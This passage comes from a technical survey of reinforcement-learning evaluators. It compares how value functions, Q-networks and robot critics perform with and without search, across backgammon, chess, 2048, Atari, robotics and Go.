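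KnightCap therefore learned its evaluator for use inside a search. Its training method, TDLeaf(λ), searches from each position in the game to find the line of best play for both sides. It then applies the TD(λ) update to the position at the end of that line, because that position's score decided the move. Starting with only material values, KnightCap rose from a rating of 1650 to 2150, human master level, in 308 games on an internet chess server. When Baxter and colleagues instead updated the positions that occurred in the games, KnightCap gained only about 200 points in 300 games. Training the evaluator on the positions it would score during search made a large difference in chess, unlike in LGammon's case.

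KnightCap also learned poorly from self-play. A version trained for 600 games against itself scored 11% against the version trained on the server. A good evaluator did not make up for shallow search. KnightCap easily beat the chess program Crafty when both searched to the same depth, but it routinely lost badly to faster programs that searched deeper.

Baxter and colleagues do not report how KnightCap played with its search switched off, so their claim about one-ply chess is a well-reasoned expectation rather than a measurement. The claim also concerns small networks. Much larger networks have since learned to play strong chess at one ply, so the tactics can evidently be learned, though this takes far more resources than in backgammon.

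### 2048: the same evaluator with and without search

The puzzle game 2048 allows a direct comparison. The player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four board, equal tiles merge into one of twice the value, and a new tile appears at random after each move. Each merge earns points equal to the value of the merged tile. The player wins by building a 2048 tile, which earns about 20,000 points in total, and can then keep playing.

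Jaśkowski (2016), in *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning*, describes *n-tuple networks*, which are evaluators made of lookup tables. Each table covers a few squares and stores one learned number for every pattern of tiles on them, and the evaluator adds up the numbers that match the board. A typical network has four tables of six squares each, with a total of about 67 million entries. It learns by temporal differences from its own games. The player picks the slide with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated value of the board as it stands before the random tile appears. As in backgammon, chance provides enough variety, and Jaśkowski found that deliberately playing moves other than the best-scoring one made learning significantly worse.

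*General Board Game Playing for Education and Research* (2019) reports the average scores of one trained evaluator of this kind at several search depths: 131,000 points without search, 174,000 with a two-ply search that averages over the random tiles, and 196,000 with a four-ply search. Search raised the score by up to 50%, but the evaluator alone scored more than six times what a player needs to win.

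Improving the evaluator can raise scores as much as adding search. Among the one-ply players that Jaśkowski surveys, average scores rose from about 100,000 to 143,000 with a larger network and more training, and to 234,000 with different table shapes. This last player outscored the 2019 evaluator searching four plies, without any search of its own. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (2021) tested stronger networks at one, three and five plies and found that performance levelled off at around five.

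## Q-networks and critics that pick actions in video games and robotics

TD-Gammon and the 2048 programs needed the rules of their games to generate the positions they scored. An agent with action values scores actions directly, so it can choose one without a world model. It can play a video game from the screen or move a robot arm from a camera image.

### Q-learning and the Deep Q-Network

*Q-learning* estimates the action values of the best possible policy from single steps of experience. Each step consists of a situation s, the action a that the agent took, the reward r and the next situation s′. The estimate Q(s,a) then moves towards a target:

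y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′).

Suppose an agent in a maze scores turning left at 0.30. It turns left, receives no reward and reaches a junction where its two options score 0.80 and 0.50. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so training raises the score for turning left. The agent has already reached the junction, so it doesn't have to predict it. The target uses the better option even if the agent then takes the other one, so an agent can learn good values from random or clumsy play.

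The *Deep Q-Network* (DQN) computes the scores with a neural network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it as an attempt to build on TD-Gammon with two decades of better hardware and deeper networks. Mnih and colleagues published the best-known version in 2015. Its training loop has five steps:

1. The network takes the last few frames of the game and outputs one score for each joystick action.
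2. The agent takes the highest-scoring action or, with a small probability ε, a random one. The random actions give it a chance to discover that it has underrated something.
3. The agent stores the step (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer*.
4. It draws a random batch of stored steps and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, (y − Q(s,a))². In the maze example, the loss is 0.42², or about 0.18.
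5. An older copy of the network computes the targets, and the agent updates this copy only occasionally. Otherwise every adjustment to the scores would also move the targets.

Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would give the network very little variety. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, an account of the 2015 work, reports that play became much worse without the replay buffer. After training, only the first two steps remain.

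### What Q-networks achieved on Atari games

Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human games tester scores 100%. Mnih and colleagues trained the same deep Q-network (DQN) design separately on 49 games, and it scored above 75% on 29 of them. The network had only three convolutional (image-processing) layers, so it probably could do little search internally, and its results are therefore fairly clean evidence of what a value estimator can do without search.

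DQN did worst in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of correct actions to earn the first reward. Q-learning cannot learn to rank actions until the player earns a reward.

Later agents still picked the action with the highest Q-value but improved how Q was learned. Rainbow, from 2018, combined six changes to DQN. One splits the network into streams for V(s) and the advantages, then adds the two to get Q. Another reduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) added six more changes and trained an agent for each game in under 12 hours on a desktop PC. These agents equalled or beat the human score on 52 of 60 games. Their average over the middle half of the results was 7.4 times the human level, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow, though both figures use each game's best evaluation during training.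 The method also learned to complete the final level of Super Mario Galaxy and to win on Mario Kart Wii's Rainbow Road, which Rainbow never finished.

The first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set was also a Q-learner, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020). The best earlier Q-learning agent had beaten the benchmark on 52 games, and MuZero, which learns a model of the game and searches with it, on 51. Agent57 receives a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns 32 policies that give different weights to this bonus and to distant rewards, and chooses among them based on their recent scores. This suggests that a lack of useful experience had held Q-learning back in the hardest games more than a lack of lookahead had.

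Agent57 needed an enormous amount of game experience. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), it scored about 3,100 points in the game Alien after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A more efficient successor scored 84,000 after one billion frames. The human benchmark is also modest, since it is based on about two hours of practice. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead compares agents with human world records, and finds that no agent had averaged 80% of those records.

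### When there are too many actions to score

An Atari joystick has at most 18 actions. For a robot arm, dividing three directions of movement and one of rotation into just ten settings each would give 10,000 combinations. A common way to avoid comparing them all is to train a second network, an actor, to output an action that the Q-function scores highly. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, considered this too unstable for large-scale training and instead sampled actions to approximate the maximum Q-value.

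QT-Opt controls a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin. At each step, it draws 64 possible movements at random and scores them with its Q-function. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the best six, draws 64 more movements from that distribution and chooses the arm's movement from them. QT-Opt uses the same procedure to find the maximum Q-value in the training target. This does not count as search in the sense used here, because QT-Opt compares individual movements and never examines a sequence of them.

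The training data came from 580,000 grasp attempts by seven robots. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the gripper was holding an object above a certain height at the end, and each step incurred a penalty of 0.05. Random movements would almost never have earned the reward, so Kalashnikov and colleagues started with a hand-written policy that succeeded 15% to 30% of the time. They switched to the learned policy once it succeeded 50% of the time.

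QT-Opt's success rate on objects absent from training was 87%. It rose to 96% after 28,000 more grasps, with the robots acting on the current Q-function. Kalashnikov and colleagues think these extra attempts helped because the robots tried actions that the Q-function had scored too highly, and the failures corrected those scores. An earlier system, which predicted only whether the next grasp would succeed, had a success rate of 78%. That system also couldn't control when the gripper opened and closed, so the difference isn't entirely due to QT-Opt considering the results of later steps.

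The arm learned to separate blocks before grasping one, to knock over a bottle that was hard to pick up, and to adjust its grip when an object slipped. The controller only compares scores for the next movement, though its behavior looks like planning. During training, the targets pass the value of a successful grasp back to the movements that made it possible. In a simpler version of the system, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 cut the success rate from 53% to 28%, which suggests that crediting earlier movements for a later grasp mattered a great deal.

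### One set of values, several ways to act

How well an agent plays also depends on how it turns its scores into actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, tested this in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything new. They trained value functions with two methods on each of eight simulated tasks, mostly involving robots. From each fixed value function they then extracted a policy in three ways:

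- *Weighted imitation* copies the recorded actions, giving each a weight of e^(αA), where A is its estimated advantage. Better actions therefore have more influence.
- *Gradient-based extraction* adjusts a policy so that its actions move up the slope of Q, with a penalty for straying from the recordings.
- *Sampling* trains a policy only to imitate, draws several actions from it and takes the one with the highest Q.

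On a walking task, the same learned values gave average scores of 99 with weighted imitation, 140 with sampling and 191 with gradient-based extraction. Switching to the other value-learning method changed these scores by at most 15 points. Gradient-based extraction roughly matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method.

Park and colleagues conclude that the extraction method often matters more than the value-learning method. They don't report how much each contributes overall, but their average scores allow a rough estimate. Each task has six scores, one for each pairing of two value-learning methods with three extraction methods. The table shows how much of the variance among those six scores each choice accounts for. The rest depends on the particular combination of methods.

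| Simulated task | Extraction method | Value-learning method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory recordings | 99% | 1% |
| Kitchen | 94% | 5% |
| Cheetah, exploratory recordings | 78% | 16% |
| Large maze, varying goals | 63% | 22% |
| Hopper | 62% | 33% |
| Walker, standard recordings | 40% | 45% |
| Object manipulation from images | 22% | 38% |
| Large maze, single task | 7% | 87% |

The extraction method accounts for more of the variance in five of the eight tasks. These shares depend on which methods Park and colleagues compared, since including one very poor extraction method would raise the figures in the first column. In the last row, one value-learning method scored zero with all three extraction methods, so better extraction could not improve its score. But in the first row, anyone who saw only the weighted-imitation agent would badly underrate its evaluator. An agent's weak play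 is therefore poor evidence that its learned evaluator is useless.

### Policies that propose and critics that choose

Sampling suits robotics because large pretrained policies already produce plausible actions. A critic can choose among these without anyone retraining the policy.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that a policy can succeed far more often when a critic chooses among its sampled actions. In a simulated task with two cubes, a policy trained only to imitate succeeded about 5% of the time. Drawing 32 actions and picking one at random gave 7%, so extra samples alone made little difference. When a critic chose between two samples, the success rate rose to 69%, and with four it reached 77%. With 32 samples it fell to 62%, probably because of the bias towards overrated actions described earlier.

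Over 30 tasks, this approach averaged 68%, compared with 48% for an actor trained with the same kind of critic. That seems to conflict with Park and colleagues, who usually found gradient-based extraction better than sampling. But Lin and colleagues also used a different critic to compare sampling with an actor trained by following the critic's gradient, and their scores imply averages of 57% for sampling and 51% for the actor. Much of the 20-point gain in the first comparison may therefore come from a weak method of training the actor.

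In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained one critic on recorded demonstrations and used it to rank actions from five existing robot policies. On six real-robot tasks, the critic raised the success rate of the Octo policy from 24% to 44%. Octo often dropped objects too early or held them too long, and the critic improved its timing. In simulation, the critic raised the average success rate of each of the five policies, but by only 1 to 7 percentage points for four of them.

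In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on a robot policy's own successes and failures. The policy turns camera images and a written instruction into bursts of eight motor commands. The researchers recorded its attempts at each task and labelled every burst with the attempt's final outcome. The critic learned to predict the chance that the robot succeeds if it carries out a given burst and then follows the policy. This is the policy's action value, the quantity in the policy improvement theorem. At each decision the policy proposes two bursts, and the critic scores each as a single action, without predicting what will happen along the way.

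*RetraQ* (2026) uses a critic to adjust a single action instead of choosing among several. It moves the policy's proposed action in the direction that raises the critic's value estimate, then pulls it back towards actions the policy could plausibly produce. The table compares these systems with and without their critics.

| Source | Test | Policy alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamoto and colleagues | Six real tasks | 24% | 44% |
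| Hsieh and colleagues | Three real tasks | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Four simulated tasks | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| *RetraQ* | Real plug insertion, two critics | 55% | 76.7% and 73.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Simulated cubes, four samples | 5% | 77% |

Some of these differences are better supported than others. Hsieh and colleagues ran 150 real trials with the critic and 150 without, and a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance about once in 8,000 such experiments. Their 3.5-point gain in simulation is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. In *RetraQ*, which used 60 trials per method, the gain is statistically significant with one critic and just short of significant with the other.

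The critic can be small. The one Hsieh and colleagues used has fewer than a million parameters, and choosing with it adds about 5% to the time per decision. They also asked GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra to choose between the two proposals. Neither achieved a higher success rate than the small critic, and GPT-6 Astra took more than seven seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 seconds for the critic.

*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) estimates how much a critic could gain by choosing among a policy's own proposals. Letting the policy make several attempts and counting the best raised the success rate from 31% to 48%, so the policy could often do the task, but not reliably.

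### How good the ranking has to be

A critic that chooses between two samples can help as soon as it ranks them slightly better than chance. Suppose each proposal is good with probability q, and one bad action ruins the task. When one proposal is good and the other bad, the critic picks the good one with probability c. The chance of a good action at each decision is then

q² + 2q(1 − q)c = q + 2q(1 − q)(c − ½).

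If the critic guesses at random, c is ½ and the result is q, the same as for the policy alone. Any c above ½ gives an improvement, which compounds over a long task. With q = 0.9 and 30 decisions, the policy alone succeeds 4% of the time. A critic that is right 60% of the time raises this to 8%, and a perfect one raises it to 74%. This compounding makes Lin and colleagues' jump from 5% to 69% with two samples less surprising.

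The same reasoning applies to an agent with no skill, which draws its two proposals at random. An action-value estimator needs only a way to compare its scores, which a programmer supplied in all of these systems, and even its first small improvement in ranking leads to better actions. This counts strongly against the claim that an evaluator doesn't help until the rest of a search exists.

The critic also has to beat chance on the actions it compares, with larger mistakes counting more. In one of Lin and colleagues' maze tasks, the imitating policy succeeded 8% of the time alone, never with a critic trained by plain Q-learning, and 57% of the time with a different critic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compares sources of candidate actions for a single critic. Candidates made by adding jagged random noise did worse than the policy alone, because the critic overrated movements unlike any in its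 training data. Candidates drawn from the policy did three points better than the policy alone, a small difference over 200 attempts. *RetraQ* reports a larger drop, from 55% success to zero, when another method followed the same critic with adjustments of the same typical size.

Picking the best of several sampled actions adds less when training has already moved the policy towards the actions its critic prefers. *OGPO* (2026) trains a robot policy aggressively against its critic and finds that picking among samples afterwards helps only marginally. It recommends skipping this step when computing time is limited.

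## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: value heads trained alongside search

In the robot systems, a critic scored single actions and a simple comparison picked one. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, uses its evaluator only inside a tree search, which it runs in every training game as well as in competition. AlphaZero extends the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). These programs show how good an evaluator can become when a world model and a selection step are already in place, whereas the assembly argument concerns an evaluator that has to be useful before those parts exist.

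In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player who completely surrounds a group of the opponent's stones removes it from the board. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess.

### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network with two heads. The policy head gives each move a probability, and the value head gives the position a number v from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) for the player to move. The network starts with random weights and learns only from games against itself.

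Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of MCTS. A simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree built so far. At every position in the tree, it takes the move with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, N(s) is the total of these counts over all moves, and c is a constant. Q(s,a) is the average score from those simulations. Suppose c is 1 and there are two moves. The first has a probability of 0.6, eight visits and an average score of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.30. The second has a probability of 0.4, one visit and an average score of 0.30, so its total is 0.30 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.90. The next simulation takes the second move because its total is higher. As a move collects visits, the second term in its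 total shrinks and its average score matters more.

When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position to the tree and runs the network on it once. The program then includes the value head's output in the average Q of every move on the path, from the perspective of the player who made that move. AlphaGo Zero does no rollouts, so all the search's information about who is winning comes from the value head, except when a simulation reaches the end of the game.

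The visit counts then decide the move. The share of simulations that took each move gives a set of probabilities π. The program samples from π for the first 30 moves of a game and afterwards takes the most visited move. When the game ends, it stores each position with its π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training reduces the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

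The first term trains the value head to predict the result. If players win 70% of the games that pass through a certain kind of position, the average result is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and v = 0.4 gives the smallest average error. The second term trains the policy head's probabilities p to match those produced by the search. The third is a small penalty on large weights θ, which limits overfitting. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games.

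The value head estimates V(s) for a policy that searches before every move. It learns from final results alone, as TD-Gammon would have with λ set to 1. If its estimates were exact, then by the policy improvement theorem, a one-ply player using them would do at least as well as the full program against an opponent that plays like the full program. If the one-ply player does worse against that opponent, errors in the value head must be the cause.

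The loss rewards the value head only for accurate prediction. A separate test measures how well the whole system plays. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games, with search, against the best network so far. The latest network starts generating the training games only if it wins more than 55% of these games.

### Go programs with parts removed

AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. AlphaGo has separate policy and value networks, and scores each new position by averaging the value network's output with the result of a rollout. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) reports a tournament that rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, with five seconds per move.

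| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

The searching versions without the policy network guide the search with a much simpler move predictor based on small patterns of stones. Adding the value network raises the rating by 474 points when the policy network and rollouts are both present, and by 620 points when only rollouts are present. When the search evaluates positions with either the value network or rollouts alone, the value network does better if the policy network is absent, but worse if it is present. The ratings are rough, though. The 239-point gap between the second and third rows implies that the version with rollouts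 should win 80% of games between the two, but it won only 61%.

No version in the table chooses moves by comparing values one ply ahead. The closest version, rated 1,655, searches for five seconds using the value network's scores. It was only moderately better than a single run of the policy network, winning about 70% of its games against it (95% confidence interval 52% to 84%).

A network's strength when it plays alone is also a poor guide to its usefulness in a search. Silver and colleagues trained a copy of the policy network by having it play earlier versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of games against the original. But the original, which imitated human experts, worked better in the search, and they suggest this is because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. A larger policy network, which averaged its output over the eight rotations and reflections of the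 board, won 69% of games against the standard one when each played alone. When each guided a search, the larger one won 5%, probably because it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5.

### What the rating of 3,055 measures

In the 2017 tournament, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 without search and the full program at 5,185. The network without search played whichever move its policy head made most probable and did not use its value head, so the 3,055 rating does not measure how well the value head can choose moves. Neither Go tournament included a one-ply player, but Ruoss and colleagues later rated one built from AlphaZero's chess network.

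The raw network was still strong. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of about 37% against the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which had a rating of 3,144 and ran a full search on 176 graphics processors. Against the full AlphaGo Zero, the formula gives the raw network about one win in 200,000 games, which is too extreme to take literally but shows how much search adds.

The value head contributed to the 3,055 rating during training. It supplied scores that the search used to compute better move probabilities, which the policy head learned to reproduce. The 2016 policy network, which learned from human moves, was rated only 1,517 when it played alone. The two tournaments share reference programs, so the ratings are roughly comparable. But the newer network is much larger, with 40 blocks of two convolutional layers each compared with 13 layers in total, and this must account for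 some of the gain.

Training both heads on a shared body also improved play with search, by about 600 Elo points. Silver and colleagues measured this by training four networks on the same self-play games, one for each combination of old or new layer design and shared or separate bodies. They attribute part of the gain to faster computation but more of it to features that serve both heads. The shared networks predicted the results of professional games better than the separate ones did, but the professionals' moves slightly worse, which suggests that better evaluation accounts for more of the gain than better move prediction.

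As with TD-Gammon, the error in predicting results is an unreliable guide to strength. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.25. On professional games, the network trained for three days had an error of 0.177, and a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days, had an error of 0.180. Both had learned to predict games between searching programs, and getting better at that need not make a network better at predicting games between humans.

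### What the value head learns first

Chess players have long had names, and chess engines have formulas, for the features that make a position good. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used these to find out what AlphaZero's value head learns and when. They saved copies of its chess network over a million training steps and fitted a simple formula to each copy's value output:

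v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

Each c measures one feature of the position, each weight w shows how strongly the output varies with that feature, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the features were differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights approached the piece values in chess textbooks after about 128,000 steps.

McGrath and colleagues also used six broader features from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8. Material, the total worth of the pieces, began to matter at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000. Control of space came late and never mattered much.

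The policy head's opening play changed later than the value head's response to material. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy head gave all 20 first moves roughly equal probability, and over the next 35,000 it began to favour standard openings. This order makes sense because the policy head learns from searches, and a search cannot distinguish a good first move from a bad one until the value head's scores reflect the advantages of a good opening. McGrath and colleagues caution that the timing depends on training settings, such as how often a newer network takes over self-play.

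Play improved over the same period. With about one second of search per move, the network from step 64,000 was about 350 Elo points stronger than the one from step 32,000, and the one from step 128,000 was another 120 to 150 points stronger. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between these versions before seeing the measurements. He found that the version from step 16,000 misjudged exchanges of pieces, and that the later ones differed mainly in how well they judged attacks on the king. His description fits the order in which the features appeared, but the policy head was improving as well, so the match results don't show how much of the gain came from the value head.

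TD-Gammon also learned simple features before those that depend on context, and it did so without search, so the order probably reflects which features are easiest to learn from game results. Humans sometimes learn in a different order. *Ladders*, zigzag chases that can cross the whole Go board, are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. A person can follow a ladder one move at a time, whereas an evaluator has to estimate the outcome from the current position.

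The chess network may do some lookahead of its own. Probes on its internal activations could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and they were more accurate in later layers. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learned to look at least one move ahead. If so, part of the value head's skill may come from a short internal search.

### MuZero and the uses of search

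AlphaZero receives the rules of the game as its world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its successor, MuZero, which learns a world model instead. MuZero converts its observations into an internal state and predicts the reward and the next internal state for any action. Two heads output a policy and a value for each state. Training runs the model forward for five steps and compares its predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets.

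The loss doesn't require the internal states to resemble the real game, so the world model improves only by making those predictions more accurate. The value head helps train the world model because the designers connected the two. In video games, the value head's training also depends on the world model through search. Its target is the reward over the next n steps plus the discounted value that a search computed for the situation reached.

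*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates three uses of MuZero's search: computing training targets for the policy, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions at test time. Variants that did not search for targets looked one step ahead instead, and variants that did not search to act followed the policy head. The table gives median scores, rounded to the nearest point, on a scale where an untrained agent scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

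| Task | Search for targets only | Search for acting in training only | Both, with no search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 0 | 28 | 33 |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 49 | 35 | 56 |
| Humanoid (standing) | 77 | 86 | 88 |
| Sokoban | 69 | 0 | 88 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46 | 58 | 93 |
| Cheetah (running) | 89 | 76 | 95 |
| Minipacman | 68 | 105 | 97 |
| Hero (Atari) | 92 | 109 | 100 |
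| Median | 69 | 67 | 90 |

A variant with none of these uses, which looked only one step ahead in training, had a median of 47. Search during training therefore accounts for most of the difference between that variant and the full program, and search at test time adds about ten more points. Better targets and better training games both help, but their importance varies. In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing unless search supplied the targets.

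The agent still needs search at test time in Go and Acrobot, unlike in the other tasks. With search, it won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but it won only 40% when it played from the policy head alone. In Acrobot, removing search cut its score by two thirds. The experiments don't isolate the cause. In Go, a fight can depend on one exact sequence of moves in a position that never occurred in training. Go was also the only task where careful exploration deep in the tree, and not just at the root, improved the learned policy. The Go agent had the fewest training steps, so its policy may also have had too little time to learn from the search results. Acrobot gives a reward only when the pendulum is close to upright, so a slightly imprecise policy can miss the reward altogether. Searching before each movement may make the agent precise enough to reach it.

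Schrittwieser and colleagues found a similar contrast in MuZero, which improved much more with extra search in Go than in Atari games. In Atari, it played well from its policy head alone and gained little beyond 100 simulations per move.

### When the value head has to choose

Hamrick and colleagues also tested the value head almost directly. They replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without using the policy head and picks the one with the highest value. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search of five steps amounts to one-ply play. This search did much worse than the policy head alone. Performance also collapsed when the true simulator replaced the learned world model, so errors in the value head must have been largely responsible.

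Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head makes its largest errors after actions to which the policy head assigns low probability. These situations are rare in training, so their scores go uncorrected, and a player that tries every action will encounter the overrated ones. MCTS mostly avoids them because it rarely visits improbable moves.

TD-Gammon had less of this problem because its evaluator chose every move in its training games. When it overrated a move, the program played that move, and the scores that followed corrected the error. QT-Opt's robots corrected overrated grasps in the same way. MuZero's poor one-ply play therefore shows that a value head trained to assist a policy can be bad at choosing actions on its own, but it is weaker evidence about an evaluator that has to choose actions throughout its training.

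### Evaluators trained without the search

AlphaGo Zero uses search from its first training game. The value head's scores are meaningless at that point, but the search already has the exact rules and a working procedure for comparing moves. As the value head improves, so does the search, which gives the value head better games to learn from. The strong value head that results does not show that a system without search would develop one.

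The value network of the 2016 AlphaGo is a partial exception, because it learned from games that the policy network played against itself without search. Silver and colleagues first trained a value network on complete human games, but it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million self-play games and trained on one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the same policy network, and needed 15,000 times less computation.

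A designer can therefore train a useful Go evaluator without searching in the training games. However, the policy network that played this evaluator's training games had started by imitating human experts, and a hand-written routine worked out the result of ladders and supplied it as an input. The later version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 learned its evaluations from games played with search. It was about 600 Elo points stronger, but its networks were also larger and trained for longer.

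In one experiment with MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed search from both training and play. They replaced the policy and value heads with a single head that estimated action values, trained it by Q-learning, and had the agent choose the action with the highest estimate. In Ms. Pacman, this agent matched R2D2, the best search-free Atari agent at the time, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. The researchers suspect that search gives the network a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, which depend on the network's own noisy estimates.

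## How strongly chess networks play with search switched off

Chess, unlike Go, has ratings for a value head that chooses moves by itself. Ruoss and colleagues ran AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in three ways. The policy-only version plays the policy head's most probable move, the value-only version uses one-ply play, and the full version searches with 400 simulations per move. All three versions of a program use the same trained network, so any difference in strength comes from how they use its outputs.

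### Three ways to play with one network

The tournament had 11 players. Besides the six versions of AlphaZero and Leela, Ruoss and colleagues entered two settings of Stockfish 16 and three *transformers* they had trained. A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models, and its layers let every part of the input exchange information with every other part. Each pair of players met in 400 games, for a total of 22,000. To set the rating scale, the researchers fixed their largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, at 2299, the rating it had earned against other bots on Lichess.

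| Network | Policy only | Values only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270M transformer | | 2299 (action values) | |

Choosing moves by value rather than policy adds 215 Elo points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, which correspond to expected scores of about 78% and 67% against the policy-only versions. Search adds another 478 and 440 points, so the full programs should score about 94% and 93% against their value-only versions. Leela's value head without search is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for most of AlphaZero's gain from search.

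The gain also depends on how much the program searches. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network whose rating rises from 1,658 with its policy alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. These ratings come from a different pool, but they suggest that 400 simulations provide only part of the possible gain from search.

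Choosing moves with the value head succeeded in chess, though it had ruined MuZero's play in Sokoban. The size of the training set may partly explain the difference. AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games, which probably included many lopsided positions. Bad chess moves also tend to lose pieces, and the value head learns early in training that missing pieces reduce a player's chances of winning.

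### Why the value head outplays the policy head

A policy head has to pick a move from the current board, while a one-ply player scores the board after the move, when the first step of any tactic has already happened. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) provide evidence that scoring the later board helps. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which Leela's policy head rejected the winning move, although intermediate layers had favoured it. In 97.0% of them, the same network's value head gave a better winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy head's choice. This shows that the two heads often disagree where the policy head goes wrong, but it doesn't measure the value head's general accuracy, because they selected only positions where the policy head fails.

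The training target is another reason. Leela's policy head learns to reproduce how a search divides its visits among the moves, and Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call this target a noisy guide to the best move for a player that doesn't search. If the policy head ranks the best move second, a search can correct the mistake because it will visit both moves, but a player that always takes the top move can't. A newer Leela network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzle positions that its policy head got wrong.

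Value-only play is slow because it needs a network evaluation for every legal move. On positions from standard openings, Ruoss and colleagues measured an average of 4.3 milliseconds per move for Leela's policy-only version, 116.8 for its value-only version and 116.1 for the version with 400 simulations. Their value-only player evaluated moves one at a time, whereas the search can probably process several positions together. In their setup, the search version took no more time than the value-only version and was 440 points stronger. The value-only version is useful as an experiment, but not for competition.

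### Chessformer, and two different Leelas

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report stronger play without search. Chessformer is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares matter to each other, such as those a rook's or knight's move apart. It trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. The researchers ran a tournament of seven players without search, with 200 games per pair, and again fixed the 270M transformer's rating at 2299. They also used the earlier study's 10,000 Lichess puzzles, each of which requires a player to find every move of the solution.

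| Network | Elo, policy | Elo, values | Puzzles, policy | Puzzles, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191M parameters | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Convolutional Leela, 195M | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | | 2299 | | 94.2% |

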